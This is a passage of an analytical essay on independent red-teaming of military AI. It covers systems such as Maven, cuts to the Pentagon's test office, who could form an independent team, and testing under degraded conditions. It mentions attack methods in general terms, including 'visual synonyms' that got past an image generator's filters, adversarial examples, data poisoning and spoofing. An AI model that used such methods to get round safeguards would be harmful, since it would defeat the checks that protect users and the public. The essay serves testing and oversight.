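# Independent red-teaming of military AI by outside ethicists, lawyers and engineers

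## Military AI, how it is tested now, and what red-teaming adds

In red-teaming, a group called the red team attacks or challenges a system or plan to expose its faults. Armed forces have long done this to their own war plans, computer-security specialists took it up in the 1980s, and AI companies now apply it to their models. Military AI is software, mostly trained on data rather than written rule by rule, that armed forces use to find targets, steer vehicles and advise commanders. The armed forces and the companies that sell the software do most of the testing. An outside red team, which could include ethicists, lawyers and engineers, answers to neither the developer nor the military unit that wants the system.

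### Three kinds of military AI

Some military AI is built into weapons or vehicles. A target-recognition model labels objects in camera images or other sensor readings, and an autonomous vehicle uses such labels to navigate or choose targets. The Russian Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into its target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists it among 26 AI-enabled military systems and describes it as widely deployed in Ukraine and reportedly able to pick out targets on its own. One of the paper's concerns about such weapons is brittleness, the often rapid drop in performance when a model meets conditions outside its training data, including changes that a person would think irrelevant. A weapon validated only in temperate Europe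 may do worse in the tropics, even if the training data covered both.

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. The best-known is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The software gathers intelligence feeds on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had 179 of these feeds. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects one, compares the time, distance and fuel that aircraft or other weapons would need to reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people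 instead of more than 2,000. This comparison measures efficiency and doesn't show how often either cell picked a wrong target.

Every US combatant command now uses Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and its uses have spread to logistics and budgeting. It is less clear who is responsible for it. Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm the name of the programme's director when Vincent asked, as reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

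General language models are the most recent addition. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks, and Claude became part of Maven. Accounts of its role differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as a sophisticated interface that connects other modules and does not itself recommend targets. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS described a larger role for language models, helping analysts interpret an enemy's intent and finding patterns across thousands of detections. A tester would need to know which account is right, because an interface can misreport what other software found, and a model that advises analysts can also give bad advice.

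After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon has since moved all of its Maven work to other vendors, its technology chief Emil Michael told reporters in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's networks are separate from GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal where Pentagon staff use versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Testing a model on the portal is therefore not the same as testing it inside Maven.

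### The scale of use in 2026

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives three figures that recur in writing on American military AI: 1,000 targets in a day, 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and a rise from one to eight AI vendors on the most classified networks. Each figure has a real origin but has changed somewhat as people repeated it.

The figure of 1,000 targets comes from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He said on 2 March 2026 that Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that had begun two days earlier, struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. In the transcript, Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine credits months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets. The link to AI comes from a Washington Post report, partly reprinted in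 The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Three people familiar with Maven told the Post that it was helping to provide and prioritise targets in real time. According to The Decoder's summary, the Post also reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets, which is more than these reports support. None of the reports separates the targets that software proposed from those already on planners' lists.

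The earliest official source for the 13,000 figure is CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, the 38th day of the campaign. It lists "13,000+" targets struck. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later repeated the number and said that the operation had "leveraged" Maven. The same article also refers to 13,000 airstrikes, and Kane and Chaudhry refer to 13,000 strikes, but targets and strikes are different units because one target may take several strikes. Stanley also did not say that AI had found all 13,000 targets. Even so, the average is about 340 targets a day, and at that pace an error in one out of a hundred would mean three or four wrong targets every day.

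On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, and added an eighth within hours. Its release lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Some of the companies were still settling their contracts that day, and the Pentagon gave no dates for deployment.

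The "one" in "one to eight" is Anthropic, which is not among the eight. Michael said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor, but the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reports that it had already deployed OpenAI and SpaceX tools for military scenarios, and several of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing rather than leading models. So although eight companies hold agreements, probably fewer have models that now advise commanders. Kane and Chaudhry's underlying complaint still holds. They argue that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match the increase in vendors, while its own strategy calls for fielding new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

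### How armed forces test now

Test and evaluation is the formal process by which a military checks that a system works, and it has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers from the contractor and the office buying the system check the parts, then the whole, against written requirements and change the design as they go. They test on a range, in a laboratory or in simulation. In operational testing, the soldiers, sailors or pilots who would use the system carry out missions with it in conditions close to combat, often against a mock enemy, to find out whether a unit equipped with the system can do its job. In the United States, each service has an operational test agency that is separate from the buying office but still part of the armed forces.

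This sequence suits AI less well than it suits a tank, which is much the same machine a year after its test. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) sets out 22 practices for testing military AI, drawn up by a group of American, Indian, European and Chinese experts. Several deal with change, including continuing to test for as long as the system is in use and having the user look for new hazards before moving it to a new setting. Continued testing matters for Maven, because any test of it with Claude inside describes a system that no longer exists. The group also wants testers to assess the assembled system as well as its components, and its summary mentions independent red-teaming alongside specific tests for attacks on data and models.

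### What a red team would find, and what it would miss

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) classes AI red-teaming as a form of test and evaluation that borrows techniques from cybersecurity. It gives the usual aim as "coverage", a full view of the ways a system could do harm, but concedes that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. In practice, red-teamers start from a harm and look for a way to cause it, while ordinary testers start from a requirement and check whether the system meets it.

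In a hypothetical case, a small reconnaissance drone carries a classifier that finds targets for an artillery unit. It labels vehicles as tank, military lorry or civilian vehicle. Nobody has yet noticed that a dark tarpaulin over a vehicle's load makes the classifier much more likely to choose "military lorry", because most of the covered lorries in its training pictures belonged to armies.

Benchmarking means running the model on a fixed set of labelled examples and reporting a score. Suppose the classifier labels 96 per cent of 10,000 pictures correctly. That score is useful for comparing it with a rival product, but the tarpaulin fault has little effect on it. If 200 of the pictures show covered farm lorries and the classifier gets half of those wrong, the fault lowers the score by only one percentage point.

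Developmental tests would show whether vibration blurs the camera and how accuracy falls with height. Operational tests might show that the radio link fails in woodland, or that tired soldiers accept whatever label appears, a tendency called automation bias. Either stage could reveal the tarpaulin fault, but only if someone thought to include a covered farm lorry in the tests.

An auditor mainly compares records with a standard. They might discover that the training set contains no winter pictures, or that the unit is flying a newer version than the one the testers approved. Such findings suggest a higher risk of errors, but they don't show how the classifier responds to a passing hay lorry.

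In a legal review of a new weapon, a state checks whether its forces can lawfully use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are parties to the protocol to carry out these reviews. Lawyers reviewing the drone and its guns would want to know whether the unit can tell military objectives from civilian objects, and they might attach conditions, such as a second check by a person before firing. They depend on engineers for error rates. If the engineers gave them the 96 per cent figure but did not mention tarpaulins, the lawyers could approve the system in good faith.

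A red team might try to get the artillery to fire at a farmer. It would cover, repaint and re-park vehicles until the label changed, then check whether an operator under time pressure caught the error and whether the list of protected sites, stored elsewhere in the system, would have stopped the shot. The team would have a fair chance of finding the tarpaulin fault. It would also learn how easily an enemy could exploit the fault by uncovering its own lorries.

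The red team's twelve failures in forty attempts do not show how often the fault occurs in normal use, because red-teamers pick cases where they expect trouble. If they had found no failures, the system could still have had faults that a different team, or one with more time or access, might have found. Red-teaming, engineering tests and legal review work best together. Once the red team has found the problem with tarpaulins, engineers can photograph a thousand covered lorries and measure the error rate, and the lawyers can reopen their review.

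### From war games to AI models

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian tabletop game of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Israeli intelligence had created a unit for a similar purpose after the 1973 war took it by surprise.

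A more technical tradition developed alongside this one. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified systems, and by the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" to attack their defences. AI developers mostly took their methods from this tradition. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since started a programme called SABER to red-team battlefield AI.

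### Extending cybersecurity, or examining the whole system

The two traditions lead to different ideas of what an AI red team is for. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming and should develop within it. Most AI systems are models embedded in ordinary software, and an attacker targets whichever part is weakest. A team that attacks only the model, or only the software, therefore fails to imitate a real adversary, and they regard that imitation as the defining feature of red-teaming.

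A review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams found that none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses or a stage for agreeing terms before the work began. The review covers only published work, and military cyber teams publish little of what they do, so the gap between the two kinds of red team may be smaller in practice.

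Sinha and colleagues accept that AI brings problems of its own. Programmers can often fix an ordinary bug with a small change to the code, but more than a decade of research has not solved the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. A red team may therefore report a fault that nobody can patch and that has to be handled with safeguards around the model. Some researchers conclude that AI needs separate institutions, including its own centres for reporting flaws, because following the cybersecurity model could impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that adversaries take the easiest path, whether it runs through the AI model or the software.

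Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began in the military as critical thinking about a plan, and that the AI field has forgotten this tradition. AI companies, they say, mostly use red-teaming to look for flaws in models they have already built. They want teams to work in seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and to ask at the first stage whether the problem needs AI at all. Breaking things is not the main purpose of this work, which calls for policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field of use as well as engineers.

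The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, as both object to testing the model alone. Majumdar and colleagues want to borrow cybersecurity's methods for reporting flaws, and Sinha and colleagues would bring in outside experts where an engagement covers harm to people or society. They disagree mainly about whether red-teaming has to involve an attacker.

On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 175 people. According to press accounts of the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, summarised by Defense One, the building had once belonged to the military base next door and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, a change the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed. Public accounts do not establish that Maven caused the error, and armies made mistakes of this kind long before AI. But no enemy had tampered with anything. A red team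 looking for ways the targeting process might kill civilians without enemy interference would have had good reason to check the age of the building record, while a team imitating a hacker would have had little.

For military AI, the wider scope seems right, and it also gives ethicists and lawyers a place on the team. But seven stages of open-ended questioning have no obvious stopping point, and Majumdar and colleagues admit that cybersecurity practice may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. Cyber red teams do usually write down rules of engagement before they start work, and a team with a remit this broad would need such rules more than most. The rules would cover which parts of the system its members may attack, for how long, and who has to read the report.

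## What makes a red team independent, and who could form one

A red team isn't independent in any useful sense if the maker of the system chooses its members, pays them and writes its rules, even if many of the members are professors.

### Six parts of independence

A red team is independent to the extent that nobody who gains from a favourable result controls it. Someone with such an interest can exert control by choosing the team's members, setting their pay, limiting the scope of the test or the information they see, restricting what they publish, or influencing their later careers. A team may be independent in only some of these respects.

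Suppose the company that makes the reconnaissance drone described earlier hires three university engineers to attack its classifier. They have tenure, so a bad report won't cost them their jobs. But the company chose them, limited the test to pictures taken in summer and owns the results. If they found the tarpaulin fault, they would have no right to tell the artillery unit. A team of soldiers from the unit's own service might see every log and design document, but they would report to a general who has already promised the drone to the front and may also sign their next appraisal.

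*Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) points out that the result of a red-team exercise depends on who decides whether an attack has succeeded. The drone's maker might count only errors that recur in one flight out of ten, while a group that speaks for farmers would count a single shot. The article also warns that loosely defined red-teaming can become a rubber stamp for a company's products. It notes that a rival's engineers, an academic laboratory and a patients' group would each look for different faults in a medical chatbot.

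A test controlled by the developer can still be useful. In OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's staff generally decide first what to test, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. Testers working on these terms found that "visual synonyms", prompts for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past the filters against sexual images in the DALL-E image generator. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Ahmad and colleagues also say that using outsiders reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is plausible for finding faults, since an outsider has no design to defend, but less plausible for reporting them, because the developer still chooses which examples to publish.

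A red team's independence also depends on who wants the system. In 2026 much of the pressure to field AI quickly comes from the top of the Pentagon. A team that reports to the Secretary of Defense may be outside the artillery unit and still work for the person pushing hardest to field the system quickly.

### The organisational models compared

The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of organisation. A carefully written contract or charter could change several of the entries.

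| Model | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls information | Who may publish | Whose careers are at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service's own red team | Service commanders | The service | Service commanders | The service | The service | Members awaiting their next posting |
| Pentagon test office (DOT&E) | The President, for the Director | The Pentagon | The Director, within the law | The services, but the Director has a legal right to see it | The Director, to Congress; the Pentagon runs the website | The Director, and staff whose posts the Secretary can cut |
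| Federally funded centre or university laboratory | The centre, for a task its sponsor wants | The sponsor | Mostly the sponsor | The sponsor | Often the centre, with the sponsor's consent | Researchers who need the next task |
| Paid contractor | The client | The client | The client | The client | The client | Staff who need the next contract |
| Government AI institute | A civilian ministry | The government | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Mostly the developer | The institute, within that agreement | Officials of the same government |
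| Nonprofit | The nonprofit | Donors | The nonprofit | The system's owner | The nonprofit | Staff who rely on donors |
| Crowd exercise | The host, or anyone may join | The host | The host | The host | Depends on the host's terms | Almost nobody |
| Standing ethics panel | A minister or company | The same minister or company | Its founder | Its founder | Often the panel | Few members, as most have other jobs |

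A service's own red team is weak on nearly every measure of independence, but it has advantages that outsiders struggle to match. Its members already hold clearances, know how units fight, and can call the commander with the power to ground a drone. A service could make the team more independent fairly cheaply by borrowing its members from a command that will never use the system and having that command write their appraisals. The team would still have trouble publishing its findings.

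### The Pentagon's test office and the cuts of 2025

Congress set up the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The services still run their own operational tests, but DOT&E reviews them, can send observers, and tells the Secretary of Defense and Congress whether the weapon works.

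The law gives the Director unusual protection. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10 Armed Forces*, a plain-language paraphrase of the statute, the President must choose the Director for fitness rather than politics and must give both Houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director works independently of the officials who buy weapons. PolicyRisk also explains that the Director may speak to the Secretary without anyone else's approval and has access to the services' test records. These rules protect the Director's appointment and access to information fairly well, but they did much less to protect the office's staff.

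On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

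The size of the cut depends on the starting count. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has a breakdown by area that adds up to 89. By any of these counts, the office lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of its civilian posts. The GAO breakdown also shows a partial, uneven recovery to 45 posts by January 2026. The cyber assessment programme was back to nine of its original ten posts, while the land warfare group had five of its original 19.

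The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Hegseth's order also ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research centre that held the raw test data, so staff lost access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of their secure rooms for work on classified systems.

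The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The fall can't be attributed to the cuts alone, because GAO found several reasons for it, including finished tests, cancelled programmes and mergers, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The same article notes that GAO identified a risk, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Former officials told Defense One in 2025 that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety.

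Besides losing staff, the office lost its senior executive deputies, whose standing had helped it argue with generals and admirals on more equal terms. This is according to GAO findings quoted in a letter to Hegseth from two Democratic lawmakers, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Hegseth chose Carroll Quade, then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, as acting head, and Quade was still acting when DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March. Nothing suggests that Quade favoured the Navy, but an acting head on loan from a service has weaker protection than a Director whose removal the President must explain to Congress. One of Hegseth's orders may have helped independence, though. It sent back civilians on loan from the services, whose careers depended on the organisations they were judging.

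These changes matter for AI partly because of how the Pentagon now buys it. The "middle tier" is a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding. In February 2026, only 15 of its roughly 110 efforts were on DOT&E's list, according to GAO figures in the lawmakers' letter. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid some operational tests. If AI programmes take fast routes, the law's protections for the Director won't help much, because the office may never look at them.

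### Losing the public reports

DOT&E writes an annual report for Congress, and for decades anyone could read the unclassified version. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, summarising a Bloomberg story, says that Amy Henninger, the office's director, gave the order. Readers now need a Pentagon access card to open them. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

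The worry has some basis, since software can now combine thousands of scattered remarks about radars and software faults in an afternoon. But the law already allows for a classified version alongside an unclassified one, and foreign intelligence services have had 25 years to download the old reports, so the removal mostly affects American readers. Even for them, the removal was incomplete at first. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, though without links to them, and posted its own copies. POGO argues that the removal appears to break two federal laws. One requires an unclassified annual report, and the other requires public access to reports that the Pentagon must send to Congress.

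The Pentagon had kept a report off its website once before. Tom Christie, who ran the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Reporters and the public could still get a printed copy of that report.

An auditor outside the executive branch can run into the same obstacle. In July 2026 the Pentagon told GAO that GAO's entire annual report on the F-35 fighter was controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government may not freely share. GAO could not release the report, for the first time in two decades of F-35 reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026). GAO works for Congress, and the Pentagon neither picks its head nor pays for its audits, but GAO still needed the Pentagon's permission to publish. An outside red team would need to settle its right to publish before starting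 work, because it would have little leverage after finding something embarrassing.

Congress has begun to respond with the defence act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. A House bill for 2027, as posted on Bill Sponsor, would also require enough deputy directors, all senior executives. A later version, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), adds the availability of annual reports to the same section's heading. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026.

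### Research centres, universities and contractors

A federally funded research centre such as IDA is a nonprofit that works mainly for government sponsors and doesn't build the weapons it studies. Its analysts can spend years on one subject, unlike a red team that meets for two weeks. But its sponsor chooses the tasks and can stop them, as happened when a memorandum ended IDA's work for DOT&E.

University laboratories that do military work have sponsors too. The House bill would make the Air Force the primary sponsor of the National Strategic Research Institute, one of a group of research centres attached to universities. If the institute later tested an Air Force targeting model, it would be evaluating its own sponsor's system. A tenured professor with no defence grant would be more independent but less likely to be given access to the model.

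A paid contractor is the easiest kind of red team to hire, but also the easiest for the client to influence. The client can choose a firm known for reporting few problems, exclude components it doesn't want tested and keep the findings private. The firm has a commercial reason to resist only if it expects other clients to read its work. One remedy is to separate the organisation that benefits from the test from the one that signs the contract. For example, DOT&E could hire the red team for an Army system and pay it the same fee whatever it found. Hegseth's memorandum made that arrangement harder because it also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, as POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains.

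### Government AI institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's science and technology ministry. Both evaluate advanced models, and neither answers to a defence ministry or a developer, so on paper they are promising candidates to form a red team.

Government AI safety institutes have moved closer to the military. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a general shift from "safety" to "security": the British institute changed its name, CAISI acquired a mandate centred on national security, and private evaluators began to work more closely with national-security bodies. This shift has some benefits for a red team, including security-cleared staff and familiarity with secret work, but it also makes an institute more likely to come to see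 the armed forces as a client.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, and the company responded by suspending access for everyone. A company might well answer questions promptly when they come from a department with that power, but it might also be slow to volunteer a weakness. RUSI reports that developers are similarly wary of the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. But the EU office's powers, including the power to appoint independent experts, are set out in published law. The American scheme for previewing new models before release uses a classified threshold, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently.

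RUSI's concern about "capture" is that governments will use a series of private negotiations to shape what AI companies offer. The danger for a red team is slightly different, because an institute that relies on a company's goodwill for access, and on the security establishment for its purpose, has two reasons to soften a report on a military model. These institutes also mostly test models, and to test a fielded drone they would need the sensors, the radio links and the artillery crew as well.

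### Nonprofits, crowds and standing panels

POGO could choose to archive the test reports, and the military could not cancel the work, because the documents had once been public. A nonprofit that wanted to fool the drone's classifier would need permission from the owner, who would set terms on what it could test and say.

Crowds have the same difficulty, because the host still writes the tasks and decides what the volunteers see. This was the case in the Pentagon's CAIRT pilot, a crowdsourced test of chatbots for military medicine. Hundreds of volunteers are nonetheless hard to intimidate, and few of them will lose a promotion over a bad result. A crowd also needs a system it can safely be given access to, which favours chatbots over missile guidance.

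Standing ethics panels are usually more open than they are powerful. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense, spent twelve months on principles for military AI. The supporting document to its *AI Principles* lists two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI experts, two practical exercises with Pentagon staff, and dozens of interviews with ethicists, lawyers, human rights experts and others. It names the outside experts. The board recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the Pentagon adopted the principles in 2020.

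None of that involved attacking a system, which a panel of busy people meeting a few times a year could not do anyway. The Secretary was also free to reject the panel's advice. But a panel could appoint the red team for each system, approve its scope and receive its report. The buyer would then no longer control three of the six parts of independence, and panel members without technical skills would not have to attack systems themselves.

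### Ethicists and lawyers inside the design team

Outsiders can also help shape a system from the start, instead of attacking it at the end. DARPA tried this on its Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy programme (URSA). The planned system, which was not a weapon, would move ahead of a patrol in a city and use AI to pick out possible threats to soldiers and civilians. An IDA group of academics, philosophers, lawyers, military experts and analysts examined the design from its inception. Daniels and Williams, two of the IDA staff involved, argued for this approach in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (2020).

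Their best example begins with the rule in international humanitarian law that soldiers must treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A machine that can't determine someone's status would therefore have to check with an operator before doing anything that might cause disproportionate harm. The designers must allow time for the operator to look when they decide how fast the machine moves and how early it alerts the operator. If a lawyer first raises this after the software is finished, the engineers may have to rebuild much of it.

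The group also kept a separate written record of legal and ethical risks, free of jargon, and walked through a mission step by step to find where control passes between person and machine. Subcontractors sometimes used different names for the same component, which caused trouble. The ethical analysis could also reveal missing research. Daniels and Williams mention that little was known about how reliably image recognition could interpret certain kinds of human behaviour, a serious gap for a system meant to spot threats in a street.

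This is a good argument for early involvement but weak evidence that early involvement works. DARPA funded the research, and the article gives no example of a component that the engineers changed or dropped because of the group's advice.

A comparable European case is the Future Combat Air System, a planned combination of crewed fighters, drones and data links. In 2019 Airbus, one of the main contractors, and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defence research institute, set up a working group on the responsible use of new technology in the system. Its members came from universities, think tanks, churches, German ministries and industry, a wider range than in the URSA group. They began while most of the aircraft existed only on paper and changing the design was cheap. But the group was never independent by the test of who appoints and who hosts, because Airbus, which hoped to build the system, had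 helped to convene it.

### Whether embedding costs independence

Embedding ethicists in a project does reduce their independence somewhat. After two years of meetings, an embedded ethicist knows the engineers, has accepted a number of compromises and has probably come to like the project. If the group approved the rule for when the machine refers a decision to its operator, its members will find it hard to say later that the rule fails. They may also share the designers' blind spots. A team that spent months discussing how to label lorries may never ask how the system handles tarpaulins, because everyone learned the problem from the same pictures.

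Bringing outsiders in only at the end also causes problems, because by then the money has been spent, the unit expects delivery, and the cheapest response to a finding is a warning in the manual. Professional testers have similarly concluded that they should be involved early. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon require their input when it plans how to acquire a weapon.

The law on DOT&E lets the Director advise on developmental testing but not run it, so the Director can raise concerns early without becoming responsible for the design. The same division would suit ethicists and lawyers. One group could join at the start, advise, and record its objections and the engineers' replies. A second group, with different members and a different funder, would then attack the finished system using that record. The attackers would save time by knowing where the designers had doubts,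 and they would have no earlier advice to defend. Two groups cost more than one, so a military would probably reserve this arrangement for systems that can get people killed.

### What each profession brings, and the objection from combat

An ethicist on a red team looks for design choices that shift risk from one group to another, says who bears the risk, and proposes cases in which the choice looks wrong. In the URSA case, the machine can reduce the risk to a patrol by treating more people as threats, or reduce the risk to residents by making the soldiers wait. Someone has to choose between these, and engineers often do so unknowingly when they set a threshold.

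The lawyer turns a general duty into a requirement that the team can test. For the rule on people of unknown status, the team can test whether the system refers uncertain cases to the operator and whether the operator has time to respond. A lawyer can also tell the team which failures would make using the system unlawful and which would only be embarrassing.

The engineer builds the attack and establishes why the system failed. If the machine fails to send a query about a man carrying a pipe, the engineer can find out whether the camera, the classifier or a slow radio link was responsible, then repeat the failure often enough to rule out bad luck. Without an engineer, the ethicist and lawyer may produce only a list of worries, while an engineer working alone may find bugs without knowing which ones could kill someone.

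Outside ethicists, lawyers and engineers may not know what combat is like, and soldiers have good reason to raise this. Civilians may invent attacks that no enemy would bother with. They may call an operator careless for accepting an AI system's label in four seconds when waiting for ten would get the patrol shot. They may also miss dangers that any sergeant would see, such as a crew that stops reading alerts after the third false alarm of the night. A few such mistakes make it easy for a commander to dismiss the whole report.

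This is a reason to put soldiers on the team, but not to leave the testing to the armed forces. The URSA group had military experts beside its philosophers, and OpenAI recruits scientists and other specialists for subjects its own staff don't know well. Combat experience also has limits. Daniels and Williams observe that developers often rely on anecdotal recollections of combat to describe where a system will operate. These are a useful start, but they aren't data. Working inside the Pentagon doesn't guarantee expertise either, since the cuts left DOT&E's officers with weapons outside their field.

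Mixed teams of civilians and soldiers meet most of the objection, provided that the soldiers are also independent. A serving officer from the unit that wants the drone has the right knowledge but also an incentive to see it approved. Better choices would be recently retired operators who don't now work for the manufacturer, or serving operators from another branch who are appraised by commanders in that branch. They should help design the attacks from the first day, because if they only comment on the draft report, the civilians will already have spent their time on the range testing the wrong things.

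## Testing under degraded and hostile conditions

A red team on the range has to choose its test conditions. Laboratories mostly test with clear images and working equipment, but soldiers work in dust and at night, sometimes against an enemy who has studied their system.

### Why laboratory scores don't carry over

In degraded conditions, a system gets less or poorer information than its designers expected. Dust can hide the road, darkness can make colours hard to distinguish, a hill can block the radio link, and a worn sensor can gradually blur its images. In hostile conditions, someone manipulates the information to cause a mistake. An enemy may set out decoys, camouflage its vehicles, poison a model's training data, or feed a sensor false inputs.

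This section treats jamming as a degraded condition, although an enemy usually causes it. A jammed satellite-navigation receiver can no longer determine its position. The vehicle's software can usually detect this, so testers would check whether the vehicle slows down, turns back or asks for help. In spoofing, the receiver accepts false signals and gives a wrong position with no sign of trouble. Testers would check whether a camera or a map reveals the error.

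The drone classifier's score of 96 per cent could hide a weakness to dust, as it hid the tarpaulin fault. Suppose the classifier labels 97 per cent of vehicles correctly in clear daylight but only 70 per cent in dust at dusk, and that pictures taken in dust at dusk make up 4 per cent of the test set. An artillery unit that flew half its missions in those conditions and half in clear daylight would get 83.5 per cent accuracy. If an enemy learned of the weakness, it would move its vehicles only in dust at dusk, and accuracy would fall to 70 per cent, probably lower once the enemy added decoys.

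Laboratory results can also make attacks look more effective than they are. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see the model's inner workings. A printed pattern that fools a model on a screen may fail outdoors because of glare, rain, the camera's angle or the drone's movement. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invited bids for a programme of field tests, therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how well attacks work in the field. That is reasonable for one technique used alone, but an enemy who combined several might do better than any published attack on a single picture.

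### SABER and the claim behind it

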